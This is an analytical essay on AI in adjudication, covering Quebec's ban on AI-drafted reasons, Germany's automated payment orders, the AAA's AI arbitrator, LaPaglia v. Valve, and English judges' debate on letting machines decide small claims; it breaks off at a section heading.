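### Is writing the reasons part of deciding?

Quebec allows judges to use AI to polish their reasons but not to draft them. One objection is that judges have long signed drafts written by other people. In the United States especially, many judges ask law clerks, often recent graduates who stay for a year or two, to write the first version of an opinion. If a judge can adopt a clerk's draft, it is not clear why she should not be allowed to adopt a program's.

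Critics of machine drafting argue that people often find out what they think by writing it down. In the Esquel case, Zacchino quoted the Argentine legal scholar Fernando Díaz Cantón, who argues that a judge who knows she must justify her conclusion has to be more rational and self-critical from the start. If she knows that a program will write the justification, she is under less pressure to reason that way.

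Estefanía's opinion adds a related argument from the American judge Jerome Frank. Frank thought that much of a judge's real work is choosing the premises, meaning the principle to apply and the facts to treat as proven. Once the judge has chosen them, the conclusion may follow almost automatically. A program that drafts the reasons makes many of these choices, as in the café dispute, where the chronology left out the phone call.

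The example of law clerks is a good answer to the strongest version of this argument. If a judge had to write every sentence to have decided a case, many respected rulings drafted by clerks would not count as decisions. *Morgan* itself allowed officials to rely on subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence. A judge can therefore sign someone else's words and still decide the case, provided that she considers it and adopts the reasons as her own.

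But the comparison with clerks depends on what clerks do besides typing. A clerk who tries to write the reasons may find that they do not work and tell the judge, who then gets the benefit of the writing without having done it. Suppose the judge has provisionally decided to disbelieve the café's owner. A clerk might point out that the printer's own reminder letter gave a lower figure, which fits the owner's story. A language model could notice this too, especially if asked to look for problems. But if the judge asks only for reasons to support her conclusion, it may write a persuasive page that omits the letter. Liu and Li had the same concern about Shenzhen's drafting model.

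The comparison with clerks also doesn't hold everywhere. Chubut's code of criminal procedure prohibits judges from delegating judicial functions to subordinate staff, invalidates anything done in breach, and treats the breach as misconduct. Zacchino considered whether a human assistant might have written the line in the judgment. He thought AI was more likely because the line was in the neutral Spanish typical of chatbots, but said that delegating the decision to staff would have been more serious. It is debatable whether drafting alone is a judicial function, but a judge in Chubut could hardly defend machine-written reasons by saying that an employee might have written them instead.

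Judges may also rely too much on clerks. Courts have tolerated clerk-written drafts for decades, which shows that the practice is workable but not that it gives litigants the attention they deserve. A chatbot could extend the practice much further, because it can draft a ruling for every case on the list, while a clerk can write only so many in a week.

Quebec's ban is probably stricter than the argument requires for routine passages, such as the history of the proceedings or the standard test for costs, but it is easier to defend for the issue that decides a case. A less restrictive rule would require the judge to write that part herself before she sees any draft. In the café case, she might write three sentences on whether she believes the owner about the phone call, and why. This would take a few minutes, and she would have to consider the reminder letter while she could still change her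 mind. If the court kept this note with its date, an appeal court could compare it with the final reasons without asking her how she reached them.

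## Payment orders issued without a judge's review

German courts issue binding orders for unpaid debts without any judge seeing the orders, and creditors can use them to seize a debtor's assets. The courts do this without modern AI. According to *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024), a report by the state statistical office, Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg, the local court in Stuttgart automated the procedure in October 1982, and the other German states gradually followed.

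### From application to enforcement

Sections 688 and following of the German Code of Civil Procedure set out the order-for-payment procedure, or *Mahnverfahren*, which covers claims for a fixed sum in euros, with no upper limit. *European payment order*, a European e-Justice Portal guide updated in September 2025, describes each step. Suppose the printer used the procedure in Stuttgart to claim €2,400 from the café.

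The printer fills in a form with the amount and a brief description of the debt. It does not attach the invoice or any other evidence, and the form does not require it to mention the phone call. If the printer applies online, the website checks the entries for plausibility as they are made. Some applicants still post a printed barcode, and the court's scanners can read up to 70 of these a minute.

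The court's program then checks whether the application is complete, whether it was sent to the right court and whether the procedure allows this kind of claim. A creditor can't use the procedure if it still owes the debtor something in return, if nobody knows the debtor's address, or if the debt comes from a consumer loan with an interest rate more than 12 percentage points above the official base rate. The court does not examine whether the claim is justified. Šijanski and Barber explain that, under the code, automated courts should deal with applications by the next business day.

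The café's owner receives the payment order with an objection form and has two weeks to respond. She must object in writing but doesn't have to use the form. Her objection prevents the printer from enforcing the order, and a late objection still does so if the court has not yet taken the next step. The case goes to a judge only if one side asks for that, which the printer can do in advance in its original application. If neither side asks, the printer has nothing it can enforce and the dispute over the €800 remains undecided.

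If the owner does not object within the two weeks, the printer can then apply for an enforcement order, stating any payments it has received. This order has the same effect as a default judgment, so the printer can start enforcing it immediately. The owner has another two weeks to object. If she does, the case goes to a trial court under section 700 of the code without either side having to ask, but the printer may continue enforcement unless a court suspends it.

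The owner can stop the first order with one written sentence, so it is closer to a formal demand than a determination. The enforcement order is a determination, and the printer can obtain it without anyone at the court considering the merits.

### How often debtors object

The Stuttgart court has handled about 30 million of these procedures since 1982 and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders. On average, 42 days pass between the application and the enforcement order. In 2023 creditors in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Stuttgart, started about 337,000 procedures, all but 3,000 of them electronically. Companies, lawyers and debt collectors accounted for 91% of these, and private citizens for less than 5%.

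The totals give only a rough upper limit on the objection rate. About a third of procedures ended without an enforcement order, so debtors probably objected to the first order in no more than a third of cases. The true rate must be lower, because some debtors paid and some creditors gave up. This limit doesn't include objections to the enforcement order itself.

### Why silence is thought to be enough

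Defenders of the procedure usually argue that it handles only claims that nobody disputes. The town of Gerlingen, near Stuttgart, advises creditors that it is suitable when both sides agree on the claim and the creditor expects no objection. A judge would have only the creditor's statement and no answer to compare it with. If the debtor does answer, a human can take over. The procedure also benefits creditors, who might otherwise write off small debts that cost too much to pursue.

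When a defendant fails to respond in an ordinary German case, the judge accepts the claimant's facts but still checks, under section 331 of the code, whether they justify the claim in law before giving a default judgment. The automated procedure leaves out this check as well. Unless the owner objected, the printer would therefore get an enforcement order even for, say, a late fee that neither the contract nor the law provided for.

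German law uses a different test for decisions by public authorities. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to fully automate an administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, such as whether to impose a fine. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether a vague standard applies, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

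Automation under section 35a therefore depends on what the law leaves open, while the payment procedure depends on whether the debtor objects. Neither test would work well for the other purpose. The café's owner and the printer either agreed on a discount or didn't, so the judge has no discretion over whether to deduct the €800, but somebody still has to decide whom to believe. If courts copied section 35a without adding a condition about disputed facts, they could automate the kind of case that most needs a hearing.

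### The people who say nothing

The defence works only if silence means that the debtor has no answer to the claim. This is probably true of most unpaid phone bills. But the owner might stay silent because she thinks a court has already decided against her, can't read German well, or is too frightened of the debt to open the envelope. Silence is much weaker evidence of agreement than the express consent that arbitration providers seek before they let a machine decide a case.

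Even if only a small share of debtors failed to object to claims they could have defended, many people would be affected. If two thirds of the 337,000 procedures in 2023 led to enforcement orders, there were about 225,000 orders. If 2% of those debtors had a good defence, 4,500 people in one German state would have received an enforceable order for money they did not owe. The 2% is invented, but a court could estimate the real figure by taking a random sample of unopposed claims, asking the creditors for their documents and contacting the debtors.

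A debtor who never receives the order has an even stronger complaint. The rule against using the procedure when the debtor's address is unknown makes this less likely, as does the second letter. If the post lost 2% of letters at random, both would go missing in only one case in 2,500. The second letter helps less if the creditor has given an old address, because the court may send both letters there. Both could also reach the right address while the debtor spends two months in hospital. German law lets a court excuse a missed deadline if the debtor was not at fault, but she has to find out about the order and ask.

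The German safeguards are good for someone who understands the letter, but they are weakest for people who are ill, have moved or don't understand official letters. A program that receives only an empty objection field can't distinguish these people from those who simply owe the money.

### When a court must look for unfair terms

The CJEU has considered this problem in cases about consumer contracts. Under a 1993 EU directive, unfair terms do not bind consumers. A standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's disadvantage. Most people have never heard of this rule, so they are unlikely to object to a payment order on that basis.

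In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), a bank sought a payment order against a man who had borrowed €30,000 for a car. His contract set interest on late payments at 29%. A Spanish court decided on its own initiative that this rate was unfair and reduced it to 19%. The bank objected that the borrower had not asked for this. The CJEU held that national law may not stop a court from checking for unfair terms when the court has the necessary information, even if the consumer has not objected. Lexgo's *ECJ holds that national courts must exclude rather than modify unfair terms* reports that the court had to remove the term entirely, not lower the rate. If courts could reduce the rate instead, a lender could put an excessive rate in every contract and lose only the excess when a court noticed.

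By then Spain had transferred uncontested cases from judges to court registrars to speed them up. *Finanmadrid EFC* (2016) concerned another car loan, with late interest of 1.5% a month and a €30 penalty for each missed instalment. The registrar ordered the borrower and his three guarantors to pay €13,447 or object within 20 days. None of them responded, and the registrar's decision became final. The judge first learned of the case more than a year later, when the lender asked for enforcement.

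The CJEU ruled that a judge must be able to check for unfair terms either before the order is issued or when the creditor tries to enforce it. The court saw a significant risk that consumers would not object because they had too little time or information, did not know their rights, or feared costs that were high compared with the debt.

In *Finanmadrid*, a human registrar issued the order but could check only the formalities and whether the amount matched the documents. A program could have made the same checks, with the same result for the borrower. Requiring a human to issue payment orders would therefore not have helped him unless that human also had the power to examine the contract.

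In *Profi Credit Polska* (2018), a borrower had secured his loan by signing a promissory note, a written promise to pay, with the amount left blank. The lender later filled in 3,268 zlotys, about €753. Unless the borrower objected, Polish law let the court check only whether the note was in order. To object, he had to set out his arguments and evidence within two weeks and pay three quarters of the court fee. The CJEU held that the procedure breached EU law because the court could not examine the loan contract and these conditions were likely to deter people from objecting.

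The Polish court did not have the loan contract, but it knew what the promissory note clause said because the lender had filed many claims there and used identical wording in all its loans. According to *Effectiveness of the UCTD revisited (once again)* (2018), a commentary on the judgment, Poland's consumer protection agency had already issued at least four decisions about the company. A program that checks each form separately would miss this pattern, but it would be easy to build a program that flags it.

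### What this would require of an automated court

The German procedure is easier on debtors than the Polish one. German debtors have the same two weeks to object, but they need no arguments or evidence and get a second chance to object. This should count in the German procedure's favour under *Profi Credit Polska*, where the CJEU assessed the Polish procedure as a whole. But the German court does not ask for the contract, so it cannot find an unfair term if the debtor does not object.

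*Banco Español* requires a check only when the court has the necessary information, which might let a court avoid the duty by collecting less. The CJEU limited this in a later dispute about European payment orders, the EU's procedure for cross-border debts. Conflict of Laws' *Consumers rights strike back* describes how a Spanish court asked the lender Bondora for its loan documents and Bondora refused. In 2019 the CJEU confirmed that courts may ask for such documents to check for unfair terms.

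Germany's limit on interest rates can partly substitute for reading the contract, because a program can check whether a loan's rate exceeds the limit. But this check would probably not have exposed the problem in *Finanmadrid*, where the ordinary interest rate was only 7% and the questionable terms were the late interest and the penalties.

An automated court could go further by requiring creditors to upload their contracts and searching them for terms that courts have already rejected. It could send unfamiliar terms to a judge, since applying a threshold isn't enough to decide whether an imbalance is significant and contrary to good faith. If an AI system also drafted the payment orders, it would be high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

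Alternatively, a judge could look at every contract before enforcement, which *Finanmadrid* would allow. At five minutes each, 225,000 cases would take only about 18,700 hours a year, or the time of 12 full-time judges in a large German state. Many of the debtors are probably businesses, which would reduce the workload further. The harder problem is that a judge who sees a new contract every five minutes might miss problems, especially if the program had found nothing wrong.

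### Estonia's "robot judge"

In March 2019, news reports said Estonia was going to automate judging. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019), citing the magazine *Wired*, reported that the Ministry of Justice had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a system for small claims. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* added that the system would analyse documents and decide disputes worth less than €7,000, and that the parties could appeal to a human judge.

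In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the ministry called the *Wired* article misleading and said that no such project, "or even an ambition", had existed in the Estonian public sector. The ministry was using machine learning to transcribe hearings and remove names from published rulings, and it did not rule out using AI to assist judges in future.

Estonia had automated much of the work on payment orders, which a single court department handles for the whole country. The department's software tracked deadlines and generated and sent all the documents, which needed no signature. Court officials still ran the procedure, but the ministry planned to automate it fully. According to NJORD Law Firm, county courts received 45,566 payment-order applications and 33,658 other civil cases in 2020, so the plan affects more than half of their civil caseload.

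The payment-order software only processes claims that nobody has contested, unlike the reported robot judge, which would have decided disputes. Full automation would still remove a useful human task. In 2022 Estonian officials were checking debtors' addresses partly by hand, which matters because a debtor can object only if the order reaches her.

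## The AI arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association

A German payment order takes effect because the debtor stays silent, but arbitration requires the parties to agree that a private person, the arbitrator, will settle their dispute. The arbitrator's award binds them much as a judgment would. An arbitrator gets authority from the parties, not from the state as a judge does. If two companies may let a retired engineer decide their dispute, it is reasonable to ask why they could not choose a program.

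Courts also check awards much less closely than appeal courts check judgments. David Horton, a law professor interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), explains that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 lets US courts set aside an award only if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or showed bias. Courts generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning, so a legal mistake that an appeal court would correct in a judgment usually stands in an award.

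The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of arbitration, and its international arm, the ICDR, launched an "AI arbitrator" on 3 November 2025. At launch, it was limited to two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm that hosted a talk by an AAA officer, calls it the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

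### From the claim to the signed award

Suppose a roofing firm claims $90,000 from a building contractor. The contractor accepts that it owes $60,000 but wants to keep the rest because the roof leaked. Their contract allows such deductions only after written notice, and the contractor gave notice by text message.

Under the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the roofer files its claim on an online platform, agrees to the process and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and a human arbitrator's pay. That is more than the printer's $2,400 invoice in the café dispute. The contractor has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the roofer gets its money back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the parties had already agreed to use the AAA. If it agrees, the two sides take turns filing arguments, evidence and legal authorities, which are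 the only materials the AI and the human arbitrator may consider.

For each side, the program extracts the claims and summarises the exhibits and authorities, and that side confirms or corrects the result. The program then summarises the whole case, with a list of issues and a timeline, and both sides can comment on the summary for the human arbitrator. This is better than a chronology that a judge might read without the parties knowing it exists. If the timeline omits the text message, the contractor can point this out before anyone decides.

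After that, the parties see nothing until the final award. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the program summarises the key issues and the human arbitrator edits the summaries. The program then analyses the issues, the arbitrator comments on the analyses, and the program drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and must normally issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

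The program also selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest, and a party can object on grounds such as bias or a lack of diligence. The program then picks a replacement.

### The results so far

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% faster than in its usual documents-only cases, and its website now calls these figures "early results." They began as test results, since the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* published very similar figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing."

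The AAA has also projected that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, as Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports. That would be a reduction of 40–50%, about twice the advertised figure. Cases would finish that quickly only if the parties file early. If they use all the time the rules allow, the response and the three main submissions alone take 40 business days, or eight weeks.

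The AAA has since opened the AI arbitrator to commercial disputes. Its website still does not give the number of cases decided or how often human arbitrators have changed a draft.

### Who decides when the arbitrator signs the draft?

Legally, the human arbitrator decides the case. The AAA states that every award "remains the human arbitrator's award, not the AI's." Its rules describe the program's role more openly: the parties consent to "have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision," with the human "reviewing, revising as needed, validating, and finalizing" it. An earlier version of this clause did not include the words "revising as needed."

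The roofer's arbitrator, like a judge who signs a clerk's draft, really decides the case only if she reads the contract and the text message and concludes for herself whether a text counts as written notice. The AAA's process gives her more chances to think than a judge gets with a finished draft, because she edits the issues first. But she could approve each stage in a minute. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* noted in March 2026 that the AAA had published no firm guidance on how closely arbitrators must review a case.

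Her review matters more than a judge's would because few checks follow it. The parties cannot object to the draft as they could to a magistrate judge's recommendation. Once she has issued the award, she may correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors, and a court will rarely look at her reasons. If the draft is wrong about the text message, she is probably the last person who can fix it.

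The fee may limit how much time the arbitrator can spend. If, say, $1,500 of it went to her and she charged $400 an hour, she would have less than four hours for the evidence, the parties' comments, the program's analyses and the draft.

The platform could keep evidence of the arbitrator's work, such as which exhibits she opened, how she edited the issues, and what she changed between the draft and the award. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would be interested to know whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. One confirmed decision would prove little, since a careful arbitrator may agree with a good draft. But if arbitrators had changed the outcome in none of 500 cases, it would mean either that the program was remarkably good or that arbitrators were not checking its drafts properly.

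The AAA could find out which by testing arbitrators, like judges, on practice files with deliberate errors. If arbitrators noted a provisional answer on each issue before seeing the program's analysis, the parties would also have a record they could use.

The parties would currently struggle to get such a record. The rules let a party request copies of case documents, but the AAA decides which are confidential, and it does not show parties the draft. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff to testify. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1941 *Morgan* ruling protects officials from similar questioning, but here the parties accept the restriction in advance.

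### LaPaglia v. Valve: an arbitrator accused of using ChatGPT

John LaPaglia buys computer games from Steam, Valve's online store. In an ordinary AAA arbitration, he claimed that Valve had an illegal monopoly that raised prices and that it had sold him a defective game. The arbitrator ruled for Valve in January 2025.

In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. He alleged that the arbitrator had combined his case with 22 others without his consent, refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and outsourced the decision to AI.

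The evidence for the last allegation was circumstantial. The hearing lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript, and the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, over Christmas and New Year. LaPaglia's side said the arbitrator had wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos and had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club. According to the petition, the award also contained claims that nobody had made in the case, including one about horror elements on the children's platform Roblox. A law clerk showed the paragraph about Roblox to ChatGPT, which answered that AI had probably written it.

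ChatGPT's answer is very weak evidence, because chatbots are poor at recognising machine-written text. The trip and the article suggest that the arbitrator had a reason to use AI and knew how, but not that he used it here. The unsupported facts are the best evidence that he did, though someone searching the web could also have added them. They would be objectionable either way, because LaPaglia had no chance to answer them.

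LaPaglia argued that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers, a ground for setting aside an award under section 10(a)(4) of the Federal Arbitration Act. Steam's terms promised "a neutral arbitrator" who would give a written decision with reasons, and LaPaglia argued that this meant a human's decision. He cited an 1853 Virginia case in which the court set aside an award after the arbitrators had asked other people to examine the accounts and adopted their conclusions without checking the vouchers themselves. The precedent fits his argument well because the court objected to the arbitrators adopting someone else's conclusions unchecked, not to their getting help.

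The federal court did not rule on this argument. Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) records that the court dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025. Bloomberg Government explains that the dispute raised no question of federal law and was worth less than the $75,000 required for a federal court to hear a case because the parties come from different states. The case therefore does not establish whether an arbitrator may delegate an award to AI. Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to set an award aside.

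Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that a Quebec court annulled the award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* because non-existent authorities were at the core of the award's reasoning. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, said that he had drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. The Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT gave a similar account, but his ruling was complete without the chatbot's text.

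### What consent can justify

The AAA's process avoids LaPaglia's main complaint because both parties know about the AI and agree to it. If the roofer and the contractor are experienced companies that choose this process after their dispute arises, neither can fairly object that a program drafted the award.

But the parties have agreed to human review as well as to the program's role. If the arbitrator signs the draft unread, they have not received the procedure they chose, and the loser could argue, as LaPaglia did, that the arbitrator exceeded her powers. However, the same rules make it hard to prove that she did not review the draft.

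It is less clear whether companies could agree to leave out the human. Amy Schmitz, a law professor also interviewed by Bloomberg Government, says the 1925 act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms. That supports allowing such an agreement, but she still considers an award made solely by AI questionable. A statute expressly allows parties to consent to a magistrate judge, whereas Congress did not have an AI arbitrator in mind when it passed the 1925 act.

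Companies also need to know what they are agreeing to. In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding decision based on the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator. The simulator could help a company decide whether to trust the system, but it could also help a company with many disputes test different versions of its argument before filing against an opponent who has never used the tool.

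Consent is much weaker in a consumer contract. Steam's customers accept its arbitration clause as part of its standard terms, and few are likely to think about who will decide a dispute. LaPaglia could at least rely on the words "a neutral arbitrator," but Valve chose those words, and another company could write "an AI arbitrator" instead. The AAA expects its tool to expand eventually into consumer and employment disputes, where one side usually writes the contract.

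Under its current rules, the AAA asks the party responding to a claim to agree on the platform, which would give a consumer a chance to refuse. But Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can also agree in advance. If the AAA accepted a clause in standard terms as advance agreement, the consumer could lose that chance. Consent would mean more if a consumer or employee had to give it after the dispute arose and could choose an ordinary arbitrator without paying more. In the EU, a court could examine whether such a clause was an unfair term, even if the consumer had not objected to it.

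Professional guidelines are mostly meant to influence the arbitrator. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, the AAA and institutions in Stockholm, Vienna, Silicon Valley and China have issued guidelines on AI. The AAA's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgement, verify AI output against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they use. An arbitrator who followed this guidance would have told LaPaglia about any use of ChatGPT, and LaPaglia could have objected before the award.

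California has gone beyond guidance with Senate Bill 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026), an arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. An arbitrator who relies on AI-generated information from outside the record must first disclose this and, as far as practical, let the parties comment.

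The law firm Reed Smith (2026) concluded from an earlier version of the bill that arbitrations based in California could not use the AAA's AI arbitrator. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) says that the enacted law leaves the boundary between assistance and delegation unresolved. The AAA can argue, as it does on its website, that its program only analyses and drafts. Its rules make that argument harder because they refer to a "preliminary decision", which sounds very much like part of a decision-making process. The parties' consent may not help, since the duty falls on the arbitrator.

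Horton warns that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law, because the U.S. Supreme Court does not let states interfere with arbitration's "fundamental attributes." If a court read California's law as forbidding the AAA's process, two companies that had knowingly chosen that process would have a good argument that the Federal Arbitration Act protects their agreement. A consumer who had only accepted standard terms might need California's protection more, but the company could make the same argument against her.

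## England and Wales: whether a machine may decide small claims

Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, a human arbitrator still signs the award, even though both parties have chosen to use a program. In England and Wales, senior judges are debating whether the courts could go further and let software decide small civil claims, mostly disputes worth £10,000 or less. The judiciary's current rules forbid this. But Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice), thinks machine-made judgments are inevitable in some fields, and two Supreme Court justices have described cases where the public might accept them.

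The debate depends partly on two factual claims, that machines will decide as well as judges and that people will accept the result. The judges mostly assert both without evidence.

### More claims than judges can read

Lord Briggs, a Supreme Court justice, wrote the 2016 review that recommended an online court for people without lawyers. In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), he predicts a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims. Someone with a grievance can now describe it to a chatbot and get a passable statement of claim in seconds, for little more than the court fee. Court staff and judges take far longer to read the statement, let alone decide the claim.

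The civil courts used to make a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges. The surplus disappeared in the pandemic, and Briggs expects the government to spend any spare money on the backlog in the criminal courts. He accepts that AI can summarise files and check drafts, but doesn't think this will raise output nearly enough. He therefore asks whether AI should replace the judge in some cases.

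Lady Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, gave Parliament a more positive account of the same trend. Many judges had told her that people without lawyers write shorter and clearer submissions when they use AI, according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). That should make each claim quicker to read, but it won't help much if the number of claims doubles. Carr also said the courts were not discussing "AIs doing the judging."

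### Routine, low-value or low-stakes

*Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026) predicted that specially built programs would decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges. Courts would at first use them only with the parties' agreement, but Vos expects people to agree routinely once they see how much time and money the programs save. His main example is compensation for personal injuries, which he considers largely mechanical once a program has access to all the relevant recent awards. In a lecture in Sydney in August, he added the valuation of shares in disputes between shareholders.

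His conditions are that people should give fully informed consent to losing a human decision, that Parliament should change the law first, and that human judges should make the final decisions on appeal. He argues that the government may use AI to set a person's pension because the person can challenge the amount in court, whereas a final judgment is the last chance to assert one's rights. By August he was less definite about appeals, and listed whether every case needs a final appeal to a human as one of the questions legislators would have to settle.

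Lord Sales, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, discussed the subject in a speech to lawyers in November 2026. Hilborne's *Sales: Train lawyers of future without AI so they can supervise it* (2026) reports that he saw low-value civil disputes as a possible area for experiments, and serious criminal cases as a very different matter. He also suggested that AI could make the first decision in areas such as planning or welfare benefits, with a human court reviewing it. According to a Bulgarian news report, *AI искове, AI съдия* ("AI Claims, AI Judge"), Sales thought automated decisions in low-value disputes might eventually be acceptable, especially if the parties agreed. He seems to see consent as helpful but perhaps not essential, whereas Vos insists on it.

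Briggs thinks judges should not settle whether a machine may decide small claims. He calls this a "democratic question" because the public uses the courts and pays for them. From discussions during his 2016 review, he guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle bought on eBay, but would want a human if she could lose her liberty, home, solvency or access to her children. He hopes to keep human judges, and urges them to work out which of their qualities a machine can't replace and to explain these to the public.

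The three judges thus use different tests. The table applies each one to four invented cases.

| Case | Is it routine? (Vos) | Is the sum low? (Sales) | Are the stakes low? (Briggs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A £100 parking charge | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| The café's disputed invoice | No, it depends on a phone call | Yes | Probably |
| A £300,000 injury claim where the defendant admits fault | Largely | No | Probably not for the claimant |
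| Eviction over £1,500 of unpaid rent | Perhaps | Yes | No, a home is at risk |

Parking disputes are an easy case for letting a machine decide. *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026) reports that Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, also named traffic and parking disputes as candidates. But a low sum does not make a case simple. The café's disputed phone call would be as hard for a program to judge in an £800 claim as in a larger one. The sum can also understate what is at stake, as in the eviction, where the tenant could lose far more than the amount in dispute.

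The best rule would probably combine the judges' tests and let a program decide a case only if the case is mechanical and a mistake would be unlikely to do serious harm. That rule would cover fewer cases than any one of the tests alone, and might not be enough to deal with Briggs's tsunami of claims.

### The case for a human judge

Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, rejects the idea completely. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* summarises an article he wrote in June 2026. He accepts that AI can help judges find their way through huge files, but argues that it can't empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies." He writes that judges rely on impressions and moral responses as well as logic, and that people will accept defeat less readily from a machine than from a person.

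Empathy clearly matters in sentencing or in deciding where a child should live, but it is harder to see what it adds to calculating a parking charge. In the café case, a judge's impression of the owner could matter a great deal if she gives evidence in person, but less if the judge has only two written statements. Sumption's argument about empathy is therefore strong for some cases and weak for others, so he needs the point about acceptance to support a complete ban.

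Lord Reed, the president of the Supreme Court, has also warned that AI could threaten public trust in the courts as much as populism does (Botsford, 2026, *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases*).

### What judges may do now

The current rules for judges in England and Wales are much closer to Sumption's view than to Vos's. The judiciary's guidance of October 2025, which EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces in full, makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name. They may use AI to summarise text, but "must always read the underlying documents." The guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis or to research matters that the judge can't verify independently. Judges generally don't have to disclose how they prepared a judgment, so a losing party may never learn that the judge used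 AI.

In October 2026, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, who was due to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls the following month, added a position statement. Legal Cheek reports that, under the statement, AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case" or replace a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) adds that a judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web.

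The two documents give different reasons for caution. The guidance advises against using current public chatbots for legal analysis because they don't do it convincingly, a reason that will no longer apply if they improve. The position statement reserves the decision for the judge however good the software becomes. Vos proposes legislation to let software decide when the parties consent. His proposal is compatible with Birss's rule, read as a description of what judges may do today.

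The courts have tested AI on summaries, transcripts, redaction, chronologies and document analysis. A judge's duty to read the underlying documents should help her notice what a chronology leaves out, but she may still read them with the program's version in mind. Dame Victoria Sharp, another senior judge, gave a lecture on judicial independence in June, *Without Fear or Favour* (2026). According to The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*, she warned of "hidden dependencies" that shape an answer before the judge has finished reasoning. She feared a gradual move from standard summaries to standard risk scores and then to standard outcomes, rather than a sudden takeover.

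A Brazilian rule could make such a drift visible. Briggs explains that Brazilian judges may choose whether to mention AI in a decision, but the court's internal system must automatically record that they used it. An English court could do the same and find out, for instance, whether judges spend less time on files that come with a summary. It would not have to ask judges about their reasoning.

### Birss and ChatGPT

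In 2023 Birss became the first British judge known to have put text from ChatGPT in a judgment, and he called the tool "jolly useful." He said that he took full personal responsibility for the text. ChatGPT had done a task he was about to do himself, he explained, and he knew the answer well enough to judge whether its version was acceptable.

Allowing a judge to ask AI only for what she already knows is a better safeguard than a general promise to check the output, because she can notice both mistakes and omissions. But the restriction also means that AI saves her some typing without helping with the unfamiliar problems that take up most of her time.

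By 2026 Birss was using AI at a later stage. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that he uploads finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot, which looks for inconsistencies and unclear passages. The tool is not always right, but he makes his decision before it can influence him. He hinted that letting AI write a judgment from scratch would go too far, a limit similar to the one Quebec's courts have set.

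Sales worries that future judges won't be able to recognise a bad answer as Birss could. Lawyers learn to do this by reading cases, drafting notes and having more experienced people correct their work, but firms are now giving these tasks to software. In Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026), he says the greater long-term danger is that people will lose "the ability to know whether it has got the answer wrong." He suggests training some lawyers without AI so that they can supervise it later.

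### A formula that already sets payment plans

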